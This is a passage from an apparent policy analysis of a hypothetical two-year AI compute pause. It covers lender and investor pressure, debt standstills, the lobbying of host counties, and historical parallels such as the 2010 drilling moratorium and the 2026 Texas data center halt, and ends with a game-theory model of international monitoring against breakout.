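It falls below 1.2 after a little over two months, so the owner fails the first quarterly check.

| Month of pause | At the example site | What the lenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income stops and the owner draws on the reserve | Nothing yet |
| 3 | The ratio is 1.1 and the owner breaches the covenant | Demand new terms or early repayment |
| 5 to 6 | The reserve runs out and the owner misses a payment | Call on a guarantor, or seize the site after any grace period |
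| 24 | The pause ends | Collect from whoever then runs the site |

Lenders rarely demand early repayment from a borrower who can't pay. They are more likely to use the breach to ask for a higher interest rate, more collateral or a say in how the borrower spends its remaining cash. They therefore start to bargain in month three and may have to take over an idle data center in month six.

Under a training ban, the shortfall is smaller, at about \$63 million a month, so the same reserve lasts much longer, more than three years. The owner would still breach the covenant by the second quarterly check, so lenders could bargain even though the owner was not about to miss a payment.

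Some borrowers would run into trouble earlier than this timetable suggests. A construction loan often lasts only until the owner can replace it with bonds, and if a pause begins before the bond sale, the loan may come due before the owner has the money to repay it. According to Parekh, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, has \$72 billion in liabilities for 51 data centers and signs leases of 15 years or more, while its customers sign for shorter terms. If those customers could stop paying during a pause, CoreWeave would still owe its landlords.

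Every owner would stop on the same day, so owners with similar reserves would run out of money at about the same time. A government that plans for pressure to peak late in a two-year pause could therefore face its first financial emergency within six months.

### What lenders gain from an early restart

Lenders may gain little from restarting an idle data center early. At month six, the example site's owner still owes about \$23 billion. Suppose the site can earn \$7.8 billion a year until six years after the shutdown order and nothing afterward, upkeep continues until the restart, and lenders discount future money at 8 percent a year.

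| Restart | Value of the site at month 6 | Lenders' share | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | \$35 billion | \$23 billion | \$12 billion |
| Month 24, as planned | \$23 billion | \$23 billion | About zero |
| Month 36, after an extension | \$16 billion | \$16 billion | Zero |

Lenders can never collect more than they are owed, so the owner gets the entire \$12 billion gain from an immediate restart. A one-year extension, however, costs the lenders \$7 billion. Lenders who trusted the end date would therefore have little reason to oppose the pause but a strong reason to oppose extending it.

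This result depends on old chips earning as much as new ones. If the site earns a third less from month 24 onward, it is worth only about \$15 billion at month six assuming a restart on schedule, and an immediate restart would save the lenders about \$8 billion. Lenders who expect the pause to be extended would also gain from an immediate restart. A firm end date and a slow fall in chip rents would each make lenders more patient.

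Even impatient lenders have choices besides pressing for a restart. They could ask for a bailout, with a better argument than most, since the government caused the loss. Or they could renegotiate the debt, which is easier for a few banks than for thousands of bondholders. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 generally forbids changing the payment dates of a publicly registered bond without each affected holder's consent, so owners with many bondholders would be more likely to end up in bankruptcy court.

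Lenders could also sell the debt, which might increase the pressure to restart. A bank that sells its \$23 billion claim for \$15 billion no longer has a stake in the pause, but the fund that buys the claim could make \$8 billion from an early restart.

Guarantors would have a similar interest. 樊 notes that makers of AI chips often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral. So the firms with the most to lose may be Broadcom, Google and the chipmakers, which have more political influence than a typical bondholder.

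The strongest pressure for a restart may come from inside the government. If several large lenders are in difficulty at month six, the central bank can see without being lobbied that a restart would help. The more debt banks and pension funds hold, the sooner finance officials are likely to argue for a restart.

### How lenders behaved in late 2026

Credit for AI tightened in the autumn of 2026 without any compute pause. Worldwide, borrowers issued \$113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only about \$23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 高, in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. The bank gave three causes. Companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, interest rates had jumped, and new data centers faced obstacles over permits, power and politics. (Texas had paused approvals of new data centers in August, as KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on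 new data center approvals pending audit* reports.)

The fall in borrowing is by itself weak evidence of how willing lenders are to lend. Morgan Stanley expected issuance to recover in the fourth quarter and thought the strongest cloud companies still had ample room to borrow. By late October, cloud companies and data center developers had sold nearly \$368 billion of bonds in 2026, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026).

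The terms of individual deals are better evidence that lenders had become nervous. CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is building a data center for Meta, sold \$2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. It had to offer 7.875 percent interest and promise to repay the principal in installments. 董 reports that all four high-yield data center bond sales since July had been at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ, which had been prominent lenders to AI projects, had also become more cautious. *Volta's \$5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that a \$5 billion deal for a project in Norway came with high interest and a credit-rating provision.

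Lenders who already held risky debt tried to sell it. 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* reports that banks offered the New Mexico loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar but found too few buyers and had to keep more of it than they had planned. This happened even before Oracle sent its notice. Afterward, Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents. Peck found that prices of related data center debt also fell, then partly recovered the same day. In October, one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15 percent, and bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that the company would miss its obligations.

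In early October, no borrower had yet been forced to withdraw a major deal. *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) reports that by November, some smaller cloud companies had shelved bond sales and lenders were tightening terms even for borrowers with guarantees from large cloud companies. This report is weak evidence because the site uses AI to help summarize other outlets' reporting, in this case from Reuters.

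In these cases lenders protected themselves by charging more, setting stricter terms and selling debt, which is some reason to expect them to negotiate before they turn to politics. But most of the borrowers were still paying, and lenders could still hope to sell debt they didn't want. Under a soft pause, every AI borrower would lose income at once, and buyers would be scarce when lenders most wanted to sell.

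If credit tightened before a pause, fewer companies could afford to build, so less new hardware would stand idle. But companies that had already built would find it harder to replace old loans and might enter the pause with smaller reserves. A government that wants to know how long the weakest owners can last should check their loan dates and reserves again just before it announces the pause.

### Suspending the debts along with the chips

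The most direct remedy is a debt standstill, in which a law or agreement suspends some payments and keeps lenders from seizing the collateral for a set time. For the example site, full debt service and upkeep over 24 months come to about \$11.6 billion, compared with about \$5.0 billion if the owner pays only interest and upkeep.

| Payments during the pause | Total over 24 months | How long the reserve lasts | Debt when the pause ends |
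|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, principal and upkeep | \$11.6 billion | 5.4 months | \$17.2 billion, if the owner makes every payment |
| Interest and upkeep | \$5.0 billion | 12.4 months | \$24 billion |
| Upkeep only | \$1.2 billion | The whole pause | \$28 billion |

If the lenders defer the principal, the owner's cash lasts more than twice as long, but it still runs out near the middle of the pause, when political resolve may also be weakening. Someone would have to supply another \$2.4 billion, perhaps from a compensation fund. If the lenders defer the interest as well, the owner needs no outside money.

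The debt is then larger when the chips come back on. To repay \$28 billion over the next six years, the owner would need about \$6.1 billion of its \$7.8 billion in annual operating cash flow. It could still make the payments if that cash flow fell by a fifth, but not if it fell by a third.

American states tried something similar for mortgages during the Great Depression. A 1933 Minnesota law let courts postpone the loss of foreclosed homes and farms until May 1935 at the latest. Meanwhile, borrowers had to pay a fair rent, and interest kept building up. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), stressing that the relief was temporary and that lenders kept their claim. A year later, in *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford*, the Court struck down a federal law that let bankrupt farmers keep mortgaged land for five years, because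 it took too much from lenders without compensation. In 1937, the Court upheld a revised law with a three-year limit.

A two-year standstill with continuing interest looks more like the laws that courts upheld. But Minnesota's borrowers were still living in their homes or working their farms, which made it reasonable to charge them rent. An idle data center produces nothing, so a court might ask who pays the lenders during the standstill.

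Wheelock (2008), in *Changing the Rules*, found that Depression-era foreclosure moratoria reduced farm foreclosures in the short run but also seem to have made loans scarcer and more expensive for later borrowers. Lenders would object that a standstill for data centers would have the same effect on credit. For a government that wants fewer new chips during a pause, expensive credit is partly a benefit. But lenders would start charging for the risk as soon as they thought a standstill likely, so even the ability to order a pause would raise the cost of building data centers.

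Suspending loan payments can lead to a fight over the interest, as it did in India during the pandemic. In March 2020, the central bank allowed lenders to suspend loan payments for three months, and later extended this to six. Interest kept building up, and borrowers asked the Supreme Court to cancel it. The government replied that cancelling it for all loans would cost more than 6 trillion rupees and wipe out much of the banks' net worth. In *Small Scale Industrial Manufacturers Association v. Union of India* (2021), the court refused to cancel the interest but barred lenders from charging interest on it.

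Data center lenders would also object that chips lose value faster than farms. A two-year standstill would extend the example loan from six years to eight. If owners replace chips every four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, the collateral could be nearly worthless long before the last payment. Lenders might accept the delay more readily if the owner promised them a share of any income above the forecast after the restart. Pension funds and insurers have a different problem because they need the interest to make their own payments.

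The law should settle in advance whether guarantors must pay during a standstill. Investors in most of Anthropic's chip debt accepted 5.75 percent interest partly because Broadcom would cover their losses after a default. If a standstill keeps anyone from declaring a default, Broadcom may never have to pay, and these investors lose protection they accepted lower interest to get. If Broadcom must pay anyway, it gains a reason to lobby for a restart. The law could also limit the standstill to borrowers who can't pay, since the largest cloud companies can probably keep up their payments.

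The standstill also has to last at least as long as the pause. If it covered only the first twelve months, payments would fall due again at month twelve and the government would face the same emergency it had avoided at month six. A few extra months after the restart would let owners find customers before the installments resume. If the government extended the pause, it would have to extend the standstill too, and lenders who had waited for the original date would have good reason to fight the extension.

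## Judging how investors and host regions will lobby

A debt standstill can keep lenders patient, but it does not bring back the income that owners and their shareholders lose. It also does not help host regions, meaning the states, counties and towns where data centers stand and pay taxes. Economic theory and three American episodes give some idea of how hard these groups would push for a restart, although none of the episodes involved switching off a running data center. The episodes are the 2026 elections, a 2010 ban on deepwater drilling, and a halt to data center approvals in Texas, part of which ended in November 2026.

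### Why owners will organize first

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a large group with more at stake in total. Successful lobbying helps every member of a group, including those who paid nothing, so each member would rather let the others pay. One member's share of the gain may be big enough to justify paying the whole bill in a small group, but almost never in a group of millions. Olson thought large groups organize only if they can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get.

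Suppose a \$50 million campaign would raise the chance of a restart at month six by one percentage point. An immediate restart at that point is worth \$12 billion to the example site's owner, so the extra chance is worth \$120 million and the owner would fund the whole campaign without help. Suppose also that the rest of the pause is worth \$1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, or \$330 billion in total. One percentage point is then worth \$10 to each of them. Five million people would have to give the full \$10 to match the owner's campaign, and each would be better off letting the others pay.

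Shareholders are on both sides of this divide. A founder who holds a tenth of an AI company is in much the same position as a site owner, while a nurse whose pension fund holds the same shares loses a little and won't organize. The nurse may still notice the loss, however. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that a handful of AI-heavy technology companies dominate the stock market's gains, so a pause would affect many retirement accounts.

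Olson's argument applies to busy data centers as much as idle ones. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) adds a reason why owners of idle ones should lobby harder. The paper asks why governments give so much support to declining industries, and its answer depends on who gets to keep what lobbying wins:

1. A company that enters an industry must spend some amount $F$ that it can't recover later.
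2. In a growing industry, newcomers arrive until an existing business is worth about $F$. If lobbying raises profits, more newcomers arrive and compete the gain away. The companies that paid for the lobbying have mostly helped their new rivals.
3. In a declining industry, an existing business is worth only $V$, which is less than $F$. Lobbying can raise its value by up to $F - V$ before anyone finds it worthwhile to enter.
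4. Owners in the declining industry therefore keep what they win, and spend more to win it.

A soft pause would immediately put AI companies in the position of a declining industry. A new site like the example site costs \$40 billion, but even six uninterrupted years of income from it would be worth only about \$37.5 billion. Nobody would build one to share in the gain from a restart, so the existing owner would keep the full \$12 billion gain.

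Freezing construction and chip purchases during a pause keeps idle hardware from piling up, but it also makes a restart more valuable to existing owners, because no newcomer will be ready to compete with them when the machines come back on. The freeze is probably still worth having, since new chips take time to buy and install and existing sites would have a head start even without it. But a government should expect the freeze to make the remaining owners lobby harder for a restart. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's result comes from a model, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

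### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The AI industry was growing in 2026, and new competitors kept entering it. By Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's reasoning, AI companies' political spending that year should be a low estimate of what they would spend during a pause.

Most of the money that reporters could trace went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent \$79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The example site would lose that much if it stood idle for three and a half days.

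The money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave \$25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic stipulated that the millions it gave to an associated nonprofit must not be spent on elections.

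The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent more than \$20 million against each other in one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent \$4.8 million on Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

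*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about \$224 million on Texas politics, far more than either network. Nearly all of it supported Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate. This spending should not be counted as data center lobbying, because Paxton wanted to ban AI data centers from rural areas and repeal their state tax breaks.

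These results are some comfort to a government that wants to defend a pause, because voters were evidently hard to sway with money on this subject. But ministers and regulators, rather than voters, would probably decide on a restart, perhaps late in the pause when public attention has moved elsewhere. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business gets its way most easily on issues few voters follow. Money that fails to sway a closely watched election could still pay for lawyers, forecasts of economic damage and meetings with officials.

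Companies have also begun funding host regions directly. Meta announced a \$1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centers. Axios also reports that OpenAI is courting state and local officials. A fire chief whose department depends on such a fund would be a more sympathetic advocate for a restart than a technology executive.

The split between the two networks might not survive a pause, because a company can favor strict safety rules and still be paying rent on idle chips. Election spending can't show whether a developer that supports regulation would also support keeping its own machines shut down in month fourteen.

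### What a host county would lose

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data center markets. Loudoun was at the top of that range, so it has good reason to worry about a shutdown.

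The money would decline gradually, however. Most of it comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, which Loudoun charges whether or not the machines are in use. The county values a machine at 50 percent of its purchase price in the first year, 40 percent in the second, and so on down to 10 percent. The rate has recently been about \$4.15 per \$100 of value. Revenue therefore falls as machines age unless owners keep buying new ones.

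Suppose the example site were in a county with these rules and had \$30 billion of equipment, a quarter of which the owner normally replaces each year. A two-year soft pause begins in January, just after the county has valued the equipment, and the owner buys no more until the pause ends.

| Tax year | Tax if the site keeps running | Tax if the site is idle |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the pause | \$436 million | \$436 million |
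| Second year | \$436 million | \$311 million |
| Year after the pause | \$436 million | \$218 million |

The county loses nothing in the first year and the most in the year after the restart. Because counties write their budgets in advance, officials would see the gap coming as soon as they accepted that the pause would last, even though receipts alone would give them little reason to complain before the halfway point. Loudoun faced a similar budget gap of roughly \$60 million in 2021, after data centers brought in less tax than it had forecast.

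The county could lose this revenue sooner if owners default. Loudoun collects the tax in May and October, and the example site's owner runs out of cash between the two installments. The \$50 million a month for upkeep did not include property tax, which would use up the reserve a little sooner. The county would probably get its money eventually, since tax claims often rank ahead of lenders' claims, but it might have to wait for a bankruptcy court. A debt standstill that kept owners solvent would also protect counties, as long as the law still required owners to pay their taxes.

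Jobs are a weaker reason for a county to object. The Virginia commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. At the peak of construction, about 1,500 people work on such a building. A pause that idled finished sites would threaten fairly few permanent jobs, and owners would keep some of those workers to guard and maintain the machines. A construction halt would put many more people out of work, though most would have moved on within a year or two anyway.

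Many host regions have less to lose than Loudoun if their data centers sit idle, because they gave up tax revenue to attract them. Texas, for example, exempts large data centers from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

Louisiana's fight against a federal drilling ban shows what a host region can do when it objects to a temporary shutdown. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the end of May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month ban on drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 rigs, but wells already producing oil kept operating, which made it closer to a training ban than to a soft pause.

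Companies that serviced the rigs sued, with the state's support. On June 22 Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the order because the government had not adequately explained why one accident justified stopping every deepwater rig. The Interior Department had also hurt its case with a safety report that gave the impression that a group of outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Several of them publicly said they had not.

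On July 12, Salazar issued a new order that stopped much the same drilling. It had a longer justification and defined the banned drilling by the rigs' equipment instead of water depth. The new end date was November 30, and Salazar kept the right to end the ban sooner if drilling could resume safely.

Louisiana politicians from both parties fought the ban. Governor Bobby Jindal, a Republican, warned that it could cost the state as many as 20,000 jobs. In July, about 11,000 people attended a rally against it in Lafayette. In September, Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, blocked a vote on President Obama's nominee for budget director, even though Obama was also a Democrat. An oil company could not have blocked that vote itself, but owners gain a host region's votes in the legislature when the region takes up their cause.

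Salazar lifted the ban on October 12, seven weeks early. It is hard to say whether he gave in. The department had issued new safety rules two weeks before, and the July order had allowed for an early end, so he had grounds for saying that the plan had worked. But the midterm elections were three weeks away, so lifting the ban also made political sense.

Yet drilling did not resume in October, because companies had to satisfy the new rules before they could get permits. Landrieu kept blocking the nominee until mid-November because of the delay. The department did not approve the first new well of the kind it had banned until February 28, 2011. The rigs' owners had shortened a six-month ban, but this kind of work stopped for nine months. The date when the machines restart is therefore a better measure of whether a compute pause has held than the date when the order ends.

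The predictions of job losses were too high. An internal Interior Department estimate in July put the loss at about 23,000 jobs. By September, a government report had lowered this to 8,000 to 12,000, most of them temporary. In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy compared employment along the Gulf Coast with employment in places that the spill and the ban had not affected. He found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's coastal parishes, including those most dependent on oil.

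BP, the company responsible for the well, had put \$100 million into a fund for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the ban. Fewer workers applied than the fund's organizers had expected, partly because rig owners kept many of their crews, expecting to need them again within months.

Aldy's study measures the net effect of the spill, the clean-up and the ban together, so it doesn't show that the ban was harmless. BP was spending heavily on the clean-up in the same parishes, and without that spending employment might well have fallen. No company would spend billions of dollars on a county because its data center had been switched off, so the comparison is reassuring only if someone else supplies the money. A government facing frightening forecasts from a host region in 2027 or 2028 can still point out that officials in 2010 cut their own estimate of job losses by about half within two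 months.

### How the Texas halt began and partly ended

In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Nine months later, with an election approaching and rural voters angry about water and power, he stopped data centers from connecting to the state's main grid. According to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), state regulators and ERCOT, which runs the grid, had to audit every data center seeking a connection before any project could move forward. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, their owners, their power and water use, and what they were doing to protect their neighbors. Connection requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of them came from data centers.

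The August 3 order had no end date. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said that such a pause "could be for one day", according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. ERCOT announced only later that the first group of about 300 projects would have to wait until mid-December, as Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports.

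It also did not affect data centers already in operation, according to the law firm Linklaters. The technology site TechSpot reported that it exempted projects outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and projects with their own power supply. Companies that supply gas and generators expected more business as a result.

New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports that utilities, power producers and data center developers largely welcomed the halt as a way to separate credible projects from speculative ones. The theory of Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud makes this less surprising. Owners of running sites lost nothing and gained some protection from newcomers. Developers in the queue had usually sunk little so far. The required financial commitment was \$50,000 per megawatt, or \$50 million for a 1-gigawatt project,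 compared with the \$40 billion sunk in the example site.

Most critics wanted a stricter halt. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle". But President Trump called the crackdown a mistake, according to *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (Lee, 2026).

On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers as well. The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) explains that this appeared to close the gap for sites with their own power. The instruction also covered the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. But the agency's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits. Two advocacy groups noticed in October, and the agency then suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper.

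Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, though ERCOT had not yet published any findings. Abbott's September letter had promised no permits until data centers completed the audits, but it also said the halt would last until agencies had acquired the information, and his office relied on this looser wording. Mesa reports that one of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a \$24 billion SpaceX data center project.

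As of early December, half of the Texas halt has ended. The environmental agency is processing permits as usual, but the first large projects are still waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT aims to publish its findings on December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and can replace Abbott's orders that day. She has promised a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections, so Texas may soon have a stricter halt than the one that lapsed.

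Electoral motives alone could explain why the permits came back. Abbott ordered the halt while he needed rural votes and lifted it once he didn't, roughly as Hinojosa had predicted for months. The owners' influence may have mattered too, but the timing fits both explanations. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought the resumption could even hurt developers by hardening Democrats' demands that Hinojosa take a firm stand. Lenders' earlier unease suggests that investors, too, had never treated the halt as a formality.

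Investors won much more clearly against a smaller government. In May 2026, Hill County in rural North Texas passed a data center moratorium of up to one year. Two weeks later, after a developer sued for \$100 million, the commissioners unanimously rescinded it (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after \$100 million lawsuit*). The county judge thought the checklist that replaced it was easier to defend legally. Hood County had twice rejected a similar measure after a state senator warned that the county had no authority to pass one (The Business Journal, 2026). One developer's lawsuit could frighten a county much more easily than a state or national government.

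### Against new sites, for the old ones

Opposition to data centers extended well beyond Texas. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or opposed development. In July, New York's governor had ordered a year-long pause on the largest new sites. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause. An exit poll found that 76 percent of voters nationwide opposed a new data center in their community (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*).

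This is also a problem for Olson's theory, or at least a limit on it. A diffuse majority beat a concentrated industry almost everywhere people could vote directly. Those who live beside a proposed site are themselves a small group with a lot at stake, and once they start a protest, millions of others can support it with little effort by voting.

Those polls were about new construction, so they don't show that host regions will support a compute pause. A region can oppose new data centers while depending on the ones it has. Loudoun did roughly this in March 2025, when its supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centers in parts of the county and began to require individual approval, but did not try to close existing ones. A county that refuses a new site gives up money that is not yet in its budget and avoids the noise, the power lines and the demand for water. If an existing site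 is idled, the county loses money that already pays for schools and still has the building.

A county that allows no new data centers has more reason to keep its existing ones running, because they are its only source of data center revenue. If a county's leaders call for a moratorium, a government should find out whether they want only to block new sites or also to idle existing ones before counting them as allies.

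A pause could raise or lower electricity bills, depending on the contracts, and this could change how host regions lobby. An idle 1-gigawatt site frees a lot of power, and voters who blame data centers for high prices might be glad to see it switched off. But if a utility has built power lines and plants for the site, it may try to recover their cost from its other customers unless the owner has promised to keep paying.

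Public opinion about AI itself might also matter more during a pause than it did in these elections. Many voters fear for their jobs, and a Pew Research Center survey found that 52 percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A region where fears are strong and little tax revenue is at stake might want a pause to last longer than the national government does.

### Predicting which side a region will take

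A planner can answer most of the questions below from public budgets, tax rules and utility contracts before announcing a pause. The first two deserve the most weight. A region with only proposed sites has little to lose, whatever its leaders say about growth, while one that already spends the tax money will probably want a restart even if its voters dislike data centers. The answers need rechecking after every election, since Abbott went from courting data centers to blocking them within nine months.

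| Question | Likely to press for a restart | Likely to accept the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data centers running or only planned? | They are running and paying taxes | Most are proposals |
| How much of the budget comes from them? | A large share, as in Loudoun | Little, perhaps because of tax breaks |
| When would the revenue fall? | Within the pause, or sooner if owners default | After the planned restart |
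| Who would lose work? | Builders and suppliers who live there | A few technicians whom owners keep on |
| What would happen to electricity bills? | Customers would inherit the cost of new lines and plants | Prices would fall, or owners must keep paying for the grid |
| Has anyone promised to replace the lost revenue? | No, or only the owners will get compensation | Yes, and the region trusts the promise |
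| What do its leaders need from voters? | They need to protect services, or have already won or lost their election | They face an election in which data centers are unpopular |
| Can the region act on its preference? | It has a senator or minister with something to block | It is a small county that a developer could sue |

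## Estimating how long fear of a cheating rival can be contained

Owners, lenders and host regions want a restart because of what the pause costs them. A government that resists them all may still restart because it fears a breakout, in which a rival country secretly or suddenly resumes AI development while others keep to the pause. Even if the rival never cheats, the government's expectation that it would learn of any cheating too late is enough to cause a restart.

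*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could contain the fear that the other is cheating. The paper applies economic theory to an invented scenario, so it is more useful for identifying what lengthens or shortens a pause than for predicting how long a real one would last.

### The temptation to cheat

In the scenario, one country (the leader) is six months ahead of the other (the follower). Both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research. At each review date, each government chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret, and a government that advances cannot return to the pause.

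Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

| What a country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
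|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out | Keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races | Races | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Keeps waiting | Breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.

### How much monitoring is enough

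Monitoring changes this if it can expose a breakout while the other country still has time to answer. Gan calls that time the response window. Let $w$ be its length in months, and let $m$ be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of a breakout under way. They then catch a cheater in time with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. The other country restarts, and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

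$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5.$$

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} \approx 0.383.$$

Here $\xi$ measures the temptation to break out. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring that a pause needs.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. A joint pause raises each country's payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, but monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month lowers it by $27m$. Neither country will therefore accept more than $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least $0.383/(1.5/27) \approx 6.89$ months, which Gan calls the critical window.

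At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so about 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate, a cheater would face only a 32 percent chance of being discovered before it caught up, but it would lose so much if discovered that the gamble isn't worth taking.

The other 68 percent of breakouts would succeed, however, and a defense minister may not be reassured that a rational rival would be indifferent about trying. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. A pause could therefore deter cheating by Gan's standard and still leave both governments afraid that the other will cheat.

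Deterrence also requires that a country that discovers a breakout would restart. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. If a race were much more dangerous, waiting might be the better choice even after the rival had cheated, in which case the threat to restart would not be credible.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose its own research closes $a$ units of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of whatever gap remains. If the leader has stopped with a gap of $G$, and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

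$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion slows down as the follower has less left to learn. In the scenario it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, which is why closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.

During a pause that both countries respect, the gap stays the same but $a$ grows. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months and that research speed doubles each time computing power quadruples. A follower that breaks out in month 24 therefore has sixteen times the computing power it had at the start and can do its own research four times as fast.

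| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most either side will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 120% |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Neither country has cheated by then, and the leader's lead is the same as on the first day, so a government that watches only the size of its lead would see no reason to worry.

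### What moves the date

The 18.9-month date depends heavily on numbers Gan chose. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and describes the paper's dates as boundaries for the stated inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
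| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |

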